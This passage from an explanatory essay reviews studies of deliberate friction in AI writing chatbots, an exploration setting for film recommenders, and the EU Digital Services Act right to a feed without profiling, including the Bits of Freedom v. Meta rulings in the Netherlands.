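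Designers could reduce this problem by automating a choice only if it is both predictable and unimportant, which would require a separate estimate of how much difference the choice could make. They could also have the agent occasionally return a predictable choice to the user, perhaps one lunch in ten. She would then have to think about something she had been glad to forget, and would usually order the same sandwich the agent would have ordered.

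## Added friction, user controls and legal rights to an unpersonalized feed

A company or a legislator can add friction to an AI system instead of retraining it. Friction is a deliberate delay or extra step in using the system. They can also give people a setting that makes a feed more varied or turns off its personalization.

### Thinking before the AI writes

A chatbot that drafts an essay on request may supply an opinion before the user has formed one. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a friction meant to prevent this, called Engage-to-Unlock. Participants wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using four summaries of evidence. They began with a version of Google's Gemini that acts as a tutor. Once their draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it, they could use a second version that would write text for them. A language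 model checked the draft, and an indicator showed their progress.

Making people wait might work as well, so the researchers gave another group the same tutor but unlocked the writing version after a delay copied from an Engage-to-Unlock participant, regardless of what the person had written by then. Of two more groups, one had an ordinary chatbot from the start and the other had no AI. Afterwards, all 398 participants worked without help to find errors in eight short AI-written passages.

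| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Equal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent checking passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock added about five minutes of writing and greatly reduced copying. The equal delay had almost exactly the same effects, so these benefits don't seem to depend on checking what people have written. They may not depend on the delay either, because both groups had a tutor that the ordinary chatbot users lacked. Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the writing version ever sent it a prompt.

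Engage-to-Unlock did better than the delay on two measures. Its users sent more prompts, and they checked the passages faster without being less accurate. Su and colleagues suggest that these users had done more of their thinking early and so needed less time later. But people with no AI, who had done all their own thinking, took nearly as long over the passages as the chatbot users. The comparison with the delay group is also imperfect, because the researchers recruited that group separately and a timer fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing version when they should have.

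Participants accepted the friction fairly well. They reported more effort than ordinary chatbot users (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers found no increase in frustration or in total time across the two tasks. However, participants received $30 for about an hour, and the researchers blocked them from pasting text from other chatbots. Outside the study, someone with a deadline could switch to a chatbot that writes the essay immediately.

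### Slower chatbots

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short answers, one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

| Condition | What the user has to do | Ownership, out of 5 |
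|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Uncover the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Work from one sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words and get about half as many back | 3.9 |
| Elenchus | Work from questions, with no answers | 4.3 |
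| No AI | Write alone | 4.7 |

Most of the frictions also helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 without AI. User Echo was the only friction that didn't reliably improve recall. Chen and Gero think this may be because people could adopt the chatbot's finished text after drafting an idea.

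All six frictions increased workload and time. Think Multiplier roughly doubled the average time, from 3.2 to 6.6 minutes. On average, every friction took longer than writing with no AI, and none matched it for ownership or recall. Someone who mainly wants to do her own thinking would therefore do better to write without AI. Friction makes more sense when she also needs something from the AI, such as facts, but these tasks required no outside knowledge.

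A feeling of ownership is also weak evidence of independent judgement, because many of the specialists who followed an AI agent's advice on analysing data felt it too.

Participants often resented the frictions. One said that writing 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off", and another padded prompts with strings of repeated letters. Elenchus helped some people think, but it frustrated a participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information. When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted a way to turn friction on and off.

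That may leave out the people who rely on AI most. In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), six designers used a tool that hid every second word of its ideas, revealed them slowly or put them as metaphors. Four found uses for at least some of this, such as thinking up their own ideas while they waited. The other two rejected it, and one of them had copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool worked normally. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are least likely to accept it. Six people are too few to establish this. They also all met the frictions in the same order, with the metaphors last, so tiredness may explain why one of the two gave up on the metaphors.

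Friction can also backfire, as it did when celebrities' reminders to go to bed increased late-night viewing. Even useful friction takes time. An employee whose chatbot now makes her think first may write better reports but have less slack if her employer expects the same number of them.

### Asking a feed for something different

Feed users may want variety rather than delay, but the controls on existing services do little to provide it. According to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok could mainly filter out words or hashtags. These filters remove topics users dislike but don't let them ask for topics they haven't tried.

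*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) proposes a setting that lets users turn on recommendations from outside their usual viewing. The system groups films with similar descriptions and finds the three groups a user has watched most often lately. When the user turns exploration on, the system draws a set share of recommendations from all the other groups, and a larger share gives a more varied list. If the share is two-thirds, a list of ten has six films from outside the user's top three groups and four from inside them.

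The system picks films at random within each group instead of choosing ones to keep her watching. This comes close to giving her unoptimized space on request.

Bianchi tested the system on 300 simulated users built from real film ratings. With lists of ten films and a history of 50, exploration reduced the average similarity between films on a list from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a measure of unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73.

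It is much less clear whether people would want such lists, because an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged preference. It received each simulated user's viewing history and picked the more appealing of two lists. The paper's abstract reports that the model preferred exploration for 72.7% of users with long histories, but this was the highest of four results. The others were 37.7%, 48.3% and 60.8%, and the average of all four is about 55%. The model also doesn't have to watch the films it picks, so its choices are weak evidence of whether people would leave the setting on.

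The recommendations were poor by the usual standard. Only 2% of the exploratory lists of ten included a film from a hidden set that the user had rated highly, compared with 80% for a conventional recommender. The same system reached only 3% with exploration turned off, so its random picks are the more likely cause. Bianchi suggests ranking the films within each group by predicted appeal, which would probably improve the lists but also bring back some of the steering. The test itself favours familiar films, because a film the user hadn't already found and rated counts as a failure even if they would have loved it.

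### Designed and experienced surprise

A varied list makes happy surprises possible but doesn't guarantee them. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, distinguish three things that researchers often call serendipity. Intended serendipity is the designer's goal, such as broadening what people watch. Afforded serendipity is what the system makes possible, and experienced serendipity is what happens to the user. Bianchi's measure of unexpectedness covers only afforded serendipity.

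Binst and Smets define the experience as a chance encounter with something both refreshing and enriching. Many earlier studies measured only whether recommendations were novel, so unfamiliar but boring films would score highly. The new questionnaire asks separately whether people found something unexpected, whether it differed from their usual choices and whether it interested them.

The paper also distinguishes kinds of surprise that play different roles in learning what one wants. In one example, a person who needs an idea for a date happens on a video of a cosy local bar. In another, someone reading the news on Reddit sees a video about foraging for plants and mushrooms and develops a new interest. The bar met an existing need, whereas the foraging video is closer to discovering, or constructing, a taste.

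The researchers tested the questions in interviews with 27 people after a normal session on services such as Instagram, TikTok and Spotify, and revised the wording after every nine interviews. Some of the answers show why surprise is hard to design. One Spotify user said he would expect to find things he didn't know about if he used the service for long enough. Someone who turns on an exploration setting may similarly come to expect unfamiliar recommendations.

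The interviews checked whether people understood the questions, not whether a high score predicts a lasting interest. The questionnaire also can't show whether a system steered the encounter. The Reddit user would give the same answers whether the video had appeared by accident or because an algorithm had predicted that it would keep them on the site. If a company trained its feed to raise people's scores, it would be optimizing for surprise as well.

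### The right to a feed without profiling

In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This roughly means a version without personalization (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Article 27 requires that people can reach this choice directly and easily, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design.

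Article 38 doesn't specify what the alternative feed should contain. It could show posts in chronological order or show everyone the most popular ones. Showing everyone the most popular posts could concentrate people's attention more on a few hits, as the Netflix model predicted.

In 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. Both apps switched users back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Users who chose the feed without profiling also lost direct access to features such as messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*.

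On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember when Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to make that option easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the court's reasoning that moving to another part of an app is not a decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months but introduced them for most users in about three, on 6 January 2026. Some 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

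Meta appealed, but in March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum total penalty to €10 million, which Meta would owe only if it didn't comply. The judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), did not settle whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had withdrawn that part of its appeal and planned to contest the question in a full trial. It also did not address the features people lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about them.

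By late August, Meta seemed to be following all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The case was then before the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders apply only in the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a victory for Meta could bring back the version used in the rest of the EU.

The case shows that a simple check can miss important details. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes official audits in which the accounting firm EY found the choice on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam District Court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's home page and both services' video sections. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has since filed a complaint against YouTube under the same three articles. EDRi objects that people who turn profiling off get a blank screen and lose their watch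 history.

### Settings and defaults

No public data seem to exist on how many people use the feeds that Article 38 requires. In August 2025, the European Commission began looking for researchers to study this. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment had started on the chronological feed, but they were volunteers in an American study, so that share is a poor estimate for Meta's European users.

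More people may want an unpersonalized feed than would look for the setting. The campaign group People v. Big Tech reported strong support in *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*. But people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* seldom opened the page that showed only accounts they followed, because those posts already appeared in their main feed. Twelve said they had stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them, including one who did so to let the system "cool down".

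If few people change settings, most will get whichever feed is the default. Suppose 60 of 100 users would prefer a feed without profiling and the other 40 would prefer one with it, but only one user in ten ever changes a setting. If the feed with profiling is the default, 6 of the 60 switch and 54 keep a feed they don't want. If the feed without profiling is the default, 4 of the 40 switch and 36 keep a feed they don't want.

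The usual objection to changing the default, that it imposes one view of what is good for people, also applies to the present default, which companies chose largely to raise engagement. But a regulator can also choose badly. In the Facebook experiment, for example, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. A mistake in a default affects nearly everyone, rather than only the people who choose an optional setting.

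European regulators are nevertheless beginning to challenge the defaults. In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break the law through features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations, which MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes as addictive design. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its feed as well, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Such changes could help people who never open their settings, including those who would reject friction if offered it.

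Platforms could require every new user to choose between a personalized and an unpersonalized feed, instead of setting a default. The EU's data protection board (EDPB, 2025) says that platforms should present the two options equally, without nudging people toward profiling, and should stop collecting data to profile anyone who has turned it off. Requiring a choice would meet the first condition. It would also let people act on a meta-preference, such as not wanting a system to learn what keeps them watching.

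But a new user has tried neither feed, and the London commuters show how rarely people test an alternative unless something makes them. A platform could give everyone two weeks with each feed, ask which they prefer and save the answer. It could ask again a year later, which is rare enough to avoid choice fatigue. Nobody seems to have tested this. The feed without profiling would have to come first, because people who tried X's algorithm kept following accounts it had shown them. A chronological feed would also be empty until the user found accounts to follow. Some people would enjoy looking for them, and others would probably leave for an app that immediately showed them something to watch.
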